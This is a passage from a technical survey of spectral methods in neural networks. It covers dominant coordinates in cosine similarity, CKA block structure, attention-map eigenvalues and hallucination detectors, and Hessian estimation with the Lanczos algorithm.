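In the transformers' late layers, these few coordinates therefore affected both the average similarity and which tokens looked similar. In GPT-2, removing only one coordinate would have hidden most of the problem, so it is worth removing several.

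The coordinates that dominated the cosines were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In every model, ranking the coordinates by this change gave a different order from ranking them by their contribution to the cosines, though less so in BERT. Raw cosine similarities may therefore barely reflect the coordinates that most affect a model's predictions.

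Their remedy is to standardise each coordinate before computing cosines, which brought the results closer to human judgements of word similarity. Before interpreting an eigenvector of a cosine matrix, one can apply the same check by removing the one to five coordinates that contribute most to the cosines and seeing whether the eigenvector remains.

### Layer comparisons determined by a few inputs

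A few unusual inputs can have a similar effect when researchers compare layers. A common measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes two layers' centred similarity matrices for the same inputs, treats each as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine between them. If the eigenvalues and eigenvectors are λᵢ and uᵢ for one layer and κⱼ and wⱼ for the other, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢκⱼ(uᵢᵀwⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² Σκⱼ²).

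A shared component with ten times the variance of another in both layers therefore counts a hundred times as much in CKA. Suppose each layer has one component with an eigenvalue of 100 and 99 others with an eigenvalue of 1. If the layers share the large component and the small components of one layer are orthogonal to those of the other, CKA is 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99, even though the shared component accounts for only about half of each layer's variance.

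*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found this kind of pattern in image classifiers that were very large for their task. A plot of CKA between every pair of layers contained big square blocks, in which many consecutive layers looked nearly identical. The layers in a block passed along the same first principal component, and removing it made the blocks much weaker. Some of these layers could also be deleted with little loss of accuracy, so the blocks reflected real redundancy.

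In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced the shared component to a small group of images with similar visual statistics. The group differed between networks trained from different random seeds and kept changing during training after the blocks had formed. A block therefore shows that the layers respond similarly to a few dominant images, but it may reveal little about how they represent the rest.

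The leading eigenvector u of each layer's similarity matrix can reveal such a group. To estimate how many inputs contribute to u, one can compute 1/Σuᵢ⁴. This equals 20 if 20 inputs have scores of equal size and the rest score zero, and is about a third of the number of inputs if the scores are Gaussian. If the estimate is very low, one can remove the dominant inputs, centre the matrices again and recompute CKA. When comparing two separately trained networks, this means removing the dominant inputs of both, because each network's group can make their CKA low even if they represent most other images similarly.

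## Reading the eigenvectors of attention maps

An attention map also records relations between tokens, but softmax and the causal mask determine part of its spectrum regardless of what the model has learned. In a causal language model, for example, the leading eigenvector is the same for every head and every text. The analyst therefore has to find the part of the spectrum that can vary before labeling any direction.

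### What the rows and the mask determine

Suppose a head produces this map for a text of three tokens:

| Receiving token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The constant vector (1, 1, 1) is a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, as in any attention map. No eigenvalue can be larger, because each row averages the entries of the vector it multiplies.

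The zeros come from the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, here 1, 0.4 and 0.2. In a causal map, each diagonal entry is a token's attention weight on itself. Changing the third row to (0, 0.8, 0.2) would leave all three eigenvalues unchanged, although the third token would no longer attend to the first.

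The left eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 is (1, 0, 0), which has all its weight on the first token. It would appear even if later tokens gave the first one almost no weight, so it is not evidence of an attention sink.

Treating the map as a Markov chain, as Erel and colleagues did in 2025, shows why. A walker jumps from token to token, with the attention weights as probabilities. The left eigenvector gives the probability that the walker is at each token after many jumps. Starting from token 3, the walker is at token 1 with probability 0.5 after one jump, 0.78 after two and 0.91 after three. The mask prevents the walker from returning to later tokens, so the walk always ends at token 1. The text affects only how fast the walker gets there. The second eigenvalue sets this speed, so each jump eventually multiplies the probability that the walker is elsewhere by 0.4.

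In a model without a causal mask, such as most vision transformers, the walker can return to any token. The final distribution then depends on the input and shows which tokens receive the most attention, directly or through other tokens. The walk uses the same map at every jump, but a transformer uses different maps in each layer and adds the results to the residual stream.

### Choosing an operator

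Researchers compute several other matrices from the same map, and their spectra differ:

| Spectrum | Values in the example | Leading vector |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the map | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | constant (right), first token (left) |
| Singular values of the map | 1.31, 0.39, 0.16 | mostly the first token (right) |
| Singular values after rescaling the columns | 1, 0.48, 0.31 | square roots of the column sums (right) |
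| Eigenvalues of the symmetrised Laplacian | 0, 0.57, 0.83 | constant, with eigenvalue 0 |

**Singular values of the map.** The leading right singular vector is about (0.96, 0.26, 0.07). It mainly reflects the total attention each token receives, given by the column sums 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) proves that the largest singular value is at least 1, and equals 1 only if every column also sums to 1. This value tends to be large when a few tokens receive most of the attention, so a strong sink can dominate the spectrum even if the head also moves useful information.

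**Rescaled columns.** One remedy is to divide each column by the square root of its sum cⱼ, which gives a matrix M with entries Aᵢⱼ/√cⱼ. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, show that the largest singular value of M is always exactly 1. Multiplying M by the vector with entries √cⱼ gives

Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ/√cⱼ)√cⱼ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = 1

for every row i, so the result is the constant vector. Both vectors have the same length, and no other vector grows when M multiplies it. The first pair of singular vectors therefore only restates the column sums.

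The second singular value, 0.48, is the first that depends on more than the column sums. Its left and right singular vectors are proportional to (5, −1, −4) and (1.7, −1.9, −1.8). They contrast the first token, which attends only to itself, with the third, which places half its attention on tokens 2 and 3.

Viganò and colleagues derive the same spectrum differently. They measure a signal's size using weights proportional to the column sums before attention, and equal weights after it. Their operator then has the same eigenvalues as MᵀM, which are the squares of M's singular values. We can split the head's value vectors into their weighted average, which every token receives equally, and deviations from that average. With size measured using the same two sets of weights, the second singular value is the largest fraction of the deviations' size that can survive attention, which is 48% in the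 example.

They tested these measures on the heads of Llama-3.1-8B with 200 inputs. Several common measures, including attention entropy and the spread of the ordinary singular values, correlated at 0.5 to 1 with the strength of the head's sink. Measures based on the rescaled spectrum depended much less on the sink and followed the dimension of the head's output more closely. A measure based on a graph Laplacian depended least on the sink, but it could not distinguish heads across the full range of output dimensions.

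**Laplacians.** A third approach turns the map into an undirected graph by averaging it with its transpose, W = (A + Aᵀ)/2, and computes the Laplacian D − W, where D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The constant vector always has eigenvalue 0. The next eigenvalue, the Fiedler value, is small if the tokens fall into two groups with little attention between them. Each token's attention to itself cancels out of D − W, so the Laplacian's spectrum doesn't depend on the weights that determine the eigenvalues of a causal map.

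LapEigvals, a hallucination detector from Binkowski and colleagues (2025), trains a classifier on the eigenvalues of D − A. If a causal map is not symmetrised first, this matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, dᵢ − Aᵢᵢ. "Laplacian eigenvalues" can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers, depending on whether the map was symmetrised.

### A baseline for softmax maps

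A large first singular value is normal even in random attention maps. Suppose there is no mask, the text has 1,000 tokens and the scores before softmax are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The first singular value is close to 1. The others come from random variation around the average weight of 1/1,000, and they are all below about 0.08 according to the Marchenko-Pastur law.

A causal map needs a different baseline. If all its scores are equal, each token averages every token up to and including itself. The sum of the squared singular values is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches 7.5 at 1,024 tokens. The largest squared singular value is at most 4, so the stable rank (the sum of the squares divided by the largest square) is at least 1.88.

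*Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) reports a median stable rank of 1.18 for GPT-2's attention maps at this length, so the first direction accounts for about 85% of the squared size. The maps are more concentrated than equal averaging under a causal mask can explain. Attention sinks are a likely reason, since a map in which every token attends only to the first token has a stable rank of 1.

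Li and Yao also offer a theory of how softmax produces such concentration. They start from the singular values of the score matrix and place them on the diagonal of an otherwise zero matrix. In a text of ℓ tokens without a mask, a token with score s then gives itself the weight

eˢ / (eˢ + ℓ − 1)

and divides the rest equally among the others. The turning point is at s = ln ℓ, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens. A score of 12 gives a self-attention weight of 99.4%, so the token attends almost entirely to itself. A score of 3 gives 2%, so the token averages nearly the whole text.

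Each token whose score is far above the turning point contributes its own direction. The tokens far below it all compute nearly the same average, so together they contribute only one. If k scores are large and k is small compared with the length of the text, the map has k + 1 singular values near 1 and the rest are close to zero.

With a causal mask, the averages do not merge into one direction, because each token averages a different stretch of text. If the small scores stay bounded and k is fixed, the stable rank approaches k + 1 without a mask but grows with the logarithm of the text's length with a causal mask. Li and Yao suggest that the extra directions may help a model that must choose among many possible continuations.

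The theory's weak point is that it replaces the score matrix with a diagonal matrix. Li and Yao support this by observing that the singular vectors of real score matrices look randomly oriented by one measure, but they point out that this does not justify the replacement. In their counterexample, every entry of the score matrix is (2 ln ℓ)/ℓ. This matrix has one large singular value, so the theory predicts two singular values near 1 after softmax. But all the scores are equal, so softmax gives a uniform map, which has only one. The singular values after softmax therefore depend on the orientation of the score matrix's singular vectors as well as on its singular values.

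The comparison with GPT-2 is also mixed. The average difference between real and predicted singular values had a median of 0.30 at 64 tokens and 0.09 at 1,024. But at 1,024 tokens, the theory gave a median stable rank of 27.5, compared with 1.18 in the real maps. The average difference barely reflects this error because it counts all 1,024 singular values equally, so 30 values that are each wrong by 1 change it by only 0.03. The theory may explain why most singular values are small, but it predicts the leading ones poorly.

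### Repeated attention and rank collapse

Concentration within one map is different from rank collapse, in which the vectors of all tokens become nearly identical after many layers. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that rank collapse happens extremely quickly in networks made only of attention layers.

Applying the three-token map repeatedly preserves the constant vector, while the components along the other eigenvectors shrink to at most 0.4 of their previous size each time. After ten applications, they are at most about 0.01% of their original size, so every token has almost the same vector. Real attention layers speed up this convergence because similar tokens receive similar scores, which makes the next map more uniform.

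The residual stream slows the collapse. Adding each layer's input to its output changes the eigenvalues from 1 and 0.4 to 2 and 1.4. Relative to the constant component, the component along the second eigenvector is multiplied by 0.7 at each layer, so about 3% of it remains after ten layers. MLPs can also separate tokens again. A nearly rank-one attention map in a full transformer is therefore not evidence that the tokens' vectors have collapsed.

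### Comparing attention across prompts

A singular vector is easier to interpret when it comes from many inputs that share the same tokens. Song and Yoo (2026) did this in *SAGE* for models that answer questions about images. For each head, they collected the scores for each part of an image while the model answered different questions, and stacked them in a matrix with one row for each step of each answer. The leading right singular vector is a pattern over the image. If the head attends to the same places whatever the question, the first component should account for most of the matrix.

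To check this, they found the 5% of image tokens with the most attention for each question and measured how much these sets overlapped. Across the layers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, the overlap correlated with the first component's share, with coefficients of 0.89 to 0.94. Attention stayed on the same places in the early and final layers but changed with the question in the middle ones. In one example, middle-layer attention moved to a menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso, and to a clock when it was about the time.

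The correlation is partly expected, because a matrix whose rows are nearly identical always has a dominant first component. Using scores from before the softmax also creates a technical problem. Adding 10 to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, but it can make the constant vector the leading singular vector. Subtracting each row's mean before computing the singular vectors removes this artefact.

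### Telling valid proofs from invalid ones

Several researchers have used attention spectra to detect false or invalid answers. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) gave seven language models mathematical proofs to read and computed the symmetrised Laplacian of each layer's average attention map. His main measure, the high-frequency energy ratio (HFER), projects the tokens' residual-stream vectors onto the Laplacian's eigenvectors and calculates what fraction of their squared norm falls on the half with the largest eigenvalues. A low value means that tokens connected by strong attention tend to have similar vectors.

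HFER therefore depends on the token activations as well as the attention map. A token with massive activations could account for most of the squared norm, so it is worth recomputing the ratio without such tokens.

The proofs were for problems from MiniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems written for the proof checker Lean. Valid proofs had lower HFER than invalid ones in all seven models, although another measure sometimes separated the two groups better. With one spectral measure and one threshold per model, Noël classified 85.9% to 95.6% of the proofs correctly, compared with 57% for always answering "invalid". When he chose the measure, layer and threshold without using the test proofs, accuracy was 82.8% to 85.9%.

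The labels make these figures hard to interpret. Humans wrote all 154 proofs initially labelled valid, and models generated all 300 labelled invalid, so a detector of human writing would also score well. Noël then examined proofs that his method classified as valid but Lean had rejected, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them as valid for each model. With 454 proofs and a fixed threshold, relabelling alone raises accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points, because each relabelled proof had been counted as an error and is now counted as correct.

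Some relabelling was reasonable, since Lean can reject a sound proof over a time limit or a missing library. But in a manual audit of 51 relabelled proofs, 13.7% were incomplete and the model had reported failure. A fairer procedure would have people check a random sample of all the proofs without knowing the detector's verdict.

Noël ran two checks on the influence of authorship. In the first, he compared 16 relabelled proofs with 16 that had genuine errors, all written by models. The Fiedler value separated the groups, with means 1.3 standard deviations apart, but the other measures did not differ significantly. In the second, he damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemmas. Mean HFER rose from 0.331 to 0.378, or 1.1 standard deviations. The second check is better evidence that errors affect the spectrum, although deleting steps also makes a proof shorter and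 less natural.

The most useful test compared proofs of the same problem. Llama-3.1-8B generated 16 attempts at each problem, and each measure was used to select the best one. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen valid proof above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
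| Random choice | 22.4% | – |
| Log-probability of the proof | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| Entropy of the token predictions | 30.4% | 0.971 |
| HFER | 34.2% | 0.962 |
| HFER and log-probability | 37.1% | 0.988 |

The model wrote all the attempts, so authorship cannot explain the gain in problems solved. The model solved more problems with HFER than with either output-based measure, even though HFER had a lower AUROC. Combining HFER with log-probability worked best. The spectrum therefore seems to add information that the model's probabilities lack.

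The result does not carry over well to ordinary mathematical prose. On 227 informal solutions, Llama-3.2-1B's best spectral threshold was 77.1% accurate, but always choosing the more common class gave 76.6%. On a balanced subset, accuracy was 68.4%. The best measure also changed from HFER to the Fiedler value, so an analyst would need new labelled examples for each kind of text.

### Estimating a model's uncertainty

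Viganò and colleagues used the rescaled spectrum to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Their method, SAUQ, measures how many directions a head uses. It takes the participation ratio, described earlier for attention weights, of M's squared singular values λᵢ and divides it by the number of tokens n:

s = (Σλᵢ)² / (nΣλᵢ²).

The three-token map has eigenvalues 1, 0.229 and 0.095, so s = 0.55. A pure sink has s = 1/n, and a head in which every token attends only to itself has s = 1.

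SAUQ selects one head in each of the middle layers and updates a confidence value after each new token:

new confidence = 0.2p + 0.8s × old confidence,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token. With p = 0.9 and an old confidence of 0.8, s = 0.55 gives a new confidence of 0.53, while s = 0.1 gives 0.24. The method averages the logarithm of the confidence over the answer and reports the result from the most uncertain layer.

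The formula comes from an earlier method, RAUQ, which uses the attention each token gives to the previous one in place of s. Comparing the two methods is informative because they share most of their procedure. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on four question-answering and two summarisation datasets. The score measures how much rejecting the most uncertain answers first improves average quality, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

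| Method | Answers generated | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUQ | 1 | 0.383 | 0.507 |
| SAUQ, generated tokens only | 1 | 0.414 | 0.376 |
| RAUQ | 1 | 0.368 | 0.414 |
| RAUQ with a LapEigvals measure | 1 | 0.328 | 0.410 |
| Average entropy of the token predictions | 1 | 0.372 | 0.446 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.296 | 0.456 |
| Agreement between samples (Laplacian) | 10 | 0.421 | 0.386 |

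SAUQ had the highest average on summarisation, but several methods that compare ten sampled answers did better on question answering. Much of its advantage in summarisation came from one dataset of dialogues, SAMSum, where SAUQ scored 0.592 and perplexity scored 0.507. On XSum, a set of news articles, SAUQ scored 0.421 and perplexity scored 0.405.

A further test suggests that token position explains part of the gain. When Viganò and colleagues replaced the column sums with equal weights, the summarisation score fell to 0.420. Weights based only on each token's position scored 0.477, recovering about two thirds of the drop. On question answering, position weights did better than column sums, with 0.403 against 0.383. The improvement over equal weights may therefore come more from correcting for early tokens than from anything specific to the text.

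### The effect of length

Attention spectra depend on how long a text is, even when its content has no effect. If every token in a causal model attends equally to all tokens up to and including itself, token i's weight on itself is 1/i. The average eigenvalue is then 0.29 for 10 tokens and 0.05 for 100. A detector based on this average could perfectly separate short answers from long ones without measuring whether they are true.

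Dahlem and colleagues show how serious this problem is on three sets of correct and hallucinated (fluent but false) answers. Answer length alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. In HaluEval, only a few percent of the shortest answers were hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest.

To control for length, they divided the answers into groups of similar length, removed any remaining linear effect of length within each group, and averaged the groups' AUROCs. This lowered the scores by up to 0.28. Their own spectral measures still had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84, so length does not explain the whole signal. On HaluEval, scores for five more recent models, including Llama-3.1-8B, ranged from 0.66 to 0.79. On TruthfulQA, every method scored close to chance.

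These scores overstate how well a detector would work in practice. For each measure, Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to decide whether high or low values should indicate a hallucination, so no score could fall below 0.5. The models also read answers supplied with each dataset instead of writing their own, so the experiment shows how attention differs when a model reads true and false text, not what happens when it makes something up.

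One of the measures, conductance, is related to the second singular value. Divide the tokens into two groups, and divide the attention between them by the total attention of the smaller group, counting both what its tokens give and what they receive. Conductance is the lowest value over all possible divisions, including ones that separate a token's role as receiver from its role as source. In the three-token example it is 1.1/2.9, or 0.38, which comes from separating the first token from the others. If φ is the conductance and σ₂ the second singular value of M, the Cheeger inequality gives

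φ²/2 ≤ 1 − σ₂ ≤ 2φ,

so a second singular value close to 1 means that attention has a bottleneck.

Dahlem and colleagues compared each attention map with random maps that had the same column sums. After this correction, the AUROC of conductance fell to 0.51–0.57, while that of σ₂ was still 0.72–0.80. Conductance was therefore mostly an indirect measure of which tokens receive attention, but σ₂ contained information beyond that. This is a good reason to use such random maps as a baseline in any study of attention spectra.

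### What spectra cannot distinguish

Dahlem and colleagues also prove that any statistic computed only from singular values or from a symmetrised spectrum stays the same if we reverse the direction of all the attention. Reversing the direction transposes the matrix. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, and symmetrising either one, by averaging it with its transpose, gives the same result. For example, we cannot use such a statistic to tell whether token 2 reads from token 1 or token 1 reads from token 2.

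A causal mask fixes the direction of attention, so this exact confusion cannot arise between two heads of a causal model, but a similar one can. Suppose the first three tokens of a four-token text attend only to token 1, and token 4 attends only to token 2. If token 4 attends only to token 3 instead, every spectrum in the earlier table stays the same, because swapping tokens 2 and 3 turns one map into the other. If token 2 is the name the model should copy, no measure based only on these spectra can detect that token 4 attends to the wrong name.

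The singular vectors preserve this information. The second right singular vector is nonzero only at token 2 in the first map and only at token 3 in the second map. Reducing an attention map to its singular values makes it easier to compare texts, but discards which tokens the information came from.

Dahlem and colleagues place LapEigvals among the methods that cannot detect direction. That classification follows if the method symmetrises the map, but not for every Laplacian. If D contains the column sums of an unsymmetrised causal map, the eigenvalues for the three-token example are 1.1, 0.3 and 0. Transposing the map replaces these sums with the original map's row sums, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on the definition of D.

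Dahlem and colleagues measure how asymmetric a map is by dividing the size of (M − Mᵀ)/2 by the size of M. This ratio doesn't depend on direction either, because reversing the map only changes the sign of M − Mᵀ. It gave an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.63 in most of their tests, but two models on HaluEval had 0.78 and 0.82. The higher score did not recur in the newer models.

### Which detector claims survive

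The hardest problem for a general hallucination detector is that the sign of the effect changes between datasets. Hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance in HaluEval but high in MedHallu. Dahlem and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of failure, in which attention is either too narrow or too spread out. Their theory allows for both but doesn't predict which one a new dataset will show. Even within a dataset, the direction was consistent across groups of different length in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset they checked. A threshold chosen on one dataset could therefore do worse than guessing on another. Dahlem and colleagues estimate that setting the direction and threshold requires 50 to 100 labelled examples.

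Noël's evidence supports a weaker version of his claim that valid proofs have a distinctive spectrum. He reports accuracies of 87% to 100% in five groups of proofs of different lengths, but accuracy can be high because most proofs in a group have the same label. The difference between valid and invalid proofs was 6.7 standard deviations for proofs with one step and 1.3 for those with at least seven. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variances, a difference of 1.3 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.82, similar to the better length-controlled results for hallucinations. The strongest evidence is still the improvement in choosing between 16 attempts, and matching those attempts for length would make it more convincing.

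SAUQ's advantage over RAUQ on summarisation is credible for the model and datasets in the table, because the two methods share the same formula. It is less clear that the spectrum detects a loss of information inside the model. The measure s divides by the number of tokens, so it falls as the text gets longer whenever the number of active directions grows more slowly than the number of tokens. Comparing summaries of equal length, from source texts of equal length, would show how much of the advantage remains without this effect.

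There is less evidence on LapEigvals. Dahlem and colleagues did not run it, and Viganò and colleagues tested only a version that replaces the trained classifier with the RAUQ formula. That version did worse than the entropy of the token predictions on both kinds of task. A trained classifier could combine the eigenvalues more effectively, but it could also learn to use length, so the original method needs a test in which length alone cannot predict the label.

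## Estimating and identifying the sharpest directions of the loss

Unlike an attention map, the Hessian is far too large to compute in full. For a model with 160 million parameters, it has about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill 100 petabytes. Researchers therefore find its leading eigenvectors, the sharpest directions of the loss, by multiplying the Hessian by vectors without ever forming the full matrix.

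### Multiplying by the Hessian

Let g(θ) be the gradient of the loss and v a direction in parameter space. The Hessian-vector product Hv gives the rate at which each entry of g changes as θ moves along v. There are two common ways to compute it.

The exact method takes the dot product of the gradient with v, which is a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the parameters:

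Hv = ∇(g(θ)ᵀv).

This needs two rounds of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients. The computation often fails for large language models because fast attention software such as FlashAttention typically cannot compute second derivatives (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*).

The finite-difference method compares ordinary gradients at two nearby points:

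Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* applies this to models whose parameters are spread over many processors. Each processor shifts only its own share of the parameters, so the method needs no communication beyond what ordinary training requires. Computing one product takes about as much work as computing two gradients. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, one product took 22 seconds on eight GPUs.

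### The Lanczos algorithm

The simplest way to find a leading eigenvector is power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by H again and again. Each multiplication scales the component along every eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue gradually takes over. The Lanczos algorithm gets more from the same number of products because it uses all of them, not only the last:

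1. Choose a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. At step k, compute Hqₖ and the number αₖ = qₖᵀHqₖ.
3. Subtract αₖqₖ from Hqₖ. From the second step on, also subtract βₖqₖ₋₁.
4. Call the length of the remainder βₖ₊₁, and divide the remainder by it to get qₖ₊₁.
5. After m steps, build a small m × m matrix T with the α values on the diagonal and the β values next to it.
6. Compute the eigenvalues of T, which approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H. If y is an eigenvector of T, then y₁q₁ + … + yₘqₘ approximates an eigenvector of H.

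For example, suppose a diagonal matrix has eigenvalues 10, 3 and 1, and the starting vector has three equal entries. After two matrix-vector products, T has eigenvalues 9.77 and 1.75, while power iteration estimates the largest eigenvalue as 9.35. The value 1.75 matches no true eigenvalue because two steps cannot separate 3 from 1. The smaller values from a short Lanczos run can be mixtures like this, so counting every one as an eigenvalue is a mistake.

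A simple check is to compute the length of Hx − λx for each estimated eigenvalue λ and unit eigenvector x. H must have a true eigenvalue within that distance of λ. Estimates of outliers far above the bulk usually pass this check after a few steps, but Kalra and colleagues note that iterative methods can need hundreds of steps and sometimes fail to converge.

Each new vector should be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually spoil this, and T then contains "ghost" copies of eigenvalues already found. Subtracting the new vector's components along all the earlier ones at every step fixes this, but requires storing those vectors. *Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) uses ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.6 million parameters, for which 100 such vectors take up 9.4 GB. For a model with 120 billion parameters, a single vector takes up 240 GB, even at two bytes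 per number.

Vigna and Bontemps reduced the memory needed by finding the eigenvectors in groups. If the columns of Q are the eigenvectors found so far, they ran Lanczos again on

(I − QQᵀ)H(I − QQᵀ).

The earlier eigenvectors have eigenvalue zero in this matrix, so its leading eigenvectors are the ones with the next largest eigenvalues. They found 45 eigenvectors of a 100-class classifier this way, 15 at a time.

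A run of m steps takes about as much computation as m Hessian-vector products. The other calculations added less than 2% in the tests in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. Estimating a histogram of the whole spectrum takes more computation because it averages several runs from different random starting vectors. Vigna and Bontemps used ten runs of 90 steps for their histogram, but only one run of ten steps to find the leading eigenvectors.

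### Choosing the finite-difference step

If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and the result is an average over the distance between them. If ε is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. The total error is at most about

(ε²/6)K + (r/ε)|g|,

where r is the relative rounding error of the arithmetic and K measures how the curvature changes along v. Halving ε divides the first term by four but doubles the second.

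*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* uses this formula to estimate that the best step is 0.001 to 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. Its tests on Pythia-160M support only the lower end of that range. The outliers were clear at steps from 0.0001 to 0.001 but disappeared at 0.00001 and 0.01, where the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. An analyst who tried only 0.01 could have concluded that the model had no dominant directions.

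The failure at 0.00001 may come from rounding of the weights themselves. The entries of a random unit vector with 160 million coordinates have a typical size of 0.00008, so this step changes a typical weight by 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding erases most changes of this size. The formula leaves out this effect, which gets worse in larger models because the entries of a unit vector get smaller.

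The same calculation casts doubt on the ten-step estimate for the 120-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. That run used a finite-difference step of 0.0001, which changes a typical weight by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the start. It also used sequences of just 64 tokens and did not reorthogonalise the Lanczos vectors. The paper interprets the model's very large negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model had not memorised the text, and suggests a link to hallucination. Numerical error is at least as likely an explanation, so these eigenvalues need confirmation before anyone interprets them.

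It is safer to repeat the calculation over a wide range of steps and keep only the eigenvalues that stay nearly constant. One can also check some products against exact ones computed with slower attention software that supports second derivatives. Storing the Lanczos vectors in a 16-bit format is less risky. In Pythia-160M, it hardly changed the spectrum as long as the rest of the Lanczos calculation used 32 bits.

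### Sampling error

Even after convergence, an eigenvector describes the loss only on the examples used to compute it. Vigna and Bontemps measured how much this matters by comparing the top nine eigenvectors from 64, 128 and 256 images with those from 512.

| Images | Largest eigenvalue | Mean cosine with the best-matching eigenvectors from 512 images | Mean angle between the nine-dimensional subspaces |
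|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 898 | 0.52 | 35° |
| 128 | 640 | 0.64 | 24° |
| 256 | 463 | 0.80 | 14° |
| 512 | 522 | – | – |

Each set of images contained the smaller sets, so the 512 images included the 256 used in the row above. Two separate samples would probably agree less. Labels for individual eigenvectors are therefore hard to trust with 128 images, the number used for most of the paper's experiments, though the subspace is more stable.

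In Pythia-160M, using 30 times as much text barely changed the spectrum. This suggests that the eigenvalue estimates are reliable, but the test did not compare eigenvectors, which can rotate among themselves while the eigenvalues stay the same.

If only the amount of curvature matters, critical sharpness takes much less compute to measure. Kalra and colleagues define it as 2/η, where η is the smallest learning rate at which the next training update would increase the loss. A short search finds η in five or six forward passes, without any Hessian-vector products, and they applied the method to models with up to 7 billion parameters.

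Critical sharpness measures curvature along the update, which may differ from the largest eigenvalue. For ordinary gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the gradient's squared components along the eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and 10% of the gradient's squared length lies along the first eigenvector, the critical sharpness is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. In one test by Kalra and colleagues on a small image classifier, the largest eigenvalue rose steadily early in training while critical sharpness hardly changed. The measure is useful for monitoring training, but it can't identify an eigenvector.

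### Leaving out the links between layers

Another way to save computation is to approximate the Hessian as block-diagonal, with one block per layer, by setting every entry that links two different layers to zero. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* tested this approximation on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. It multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector v and took the part of the result belonging to one layer. It then set v to zero outside that layer, multiplied again and compared the two results. Averaged over the layers, the relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity was 0.31.

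For a random v, the contributions from inside and outside the layer are uncorrelated on average. The squared relative error, 0.94² or about 88%, therefore estimates how much of the sum of squared entries in that layer's rows comes from entries linking it to other layers. If all entries had the same typical size and all layers had the same number of parameters, this share would be 27/28, or 96%. Entries within a layer are therefore larger than average, but the entries linking layers are too large to ignore.

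A second test, on a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, gave a relative error of 1.21 and a cosine of 0.004. These numbers are less credible because, with exact products, the squared error should on average be no larger than the squared length of the full result. A relative error well above 1 suggests that noise affected the products, so the numbers may reflect rounding errors more than strong links between layers.

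Neither test shows what happens to the leading eigenvectors. A random vector in p dimensions has a squared component of about 1/p along each eigenvector, so an eigenvalue λ contributes about λ²/p to the squared length of Hv. If one eigenvalue is 100 and 100 million others are 0.1, the large one contributes about 1% of the squared length. The block-diagonal approximation could therefore pass the test even if it badly distorts the leading eigenvector, and could fail despite reproducing it well.

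For example, suppose two layers have one parameter each and the Hessian has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The leading eigenvalue is 1.9, along (1, 1)/√2. Without the off-diagonal entries, which link the layers, both eigenvalues are 1 and there is no leading direction. To test directly how much these links contribute, one could find the leading eigenvector v of the full Hessian and compute vᵀHv with and without them, which gives 1.9 and 1 here. This takes one additional Hessian-vector product per layer.

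### The two parts of the Hessian

To identify the sharp directions, it helps to separate the curvature of the loss function from the curvature of the network. Let zₖ be the score that the network gives to class k before the softmax, pₖ the resulting probability, and yₖ = 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. By the chain rule, the Hessian is the average over examples of

JᵀSJ + Σₖ(pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ,

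where the rows of J are the gradients of the scores with respect to the parameters and S is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the scores. The average of JᵀSJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The remaining term is the residual part, which exists because the scores are not linear functions of the parameters.

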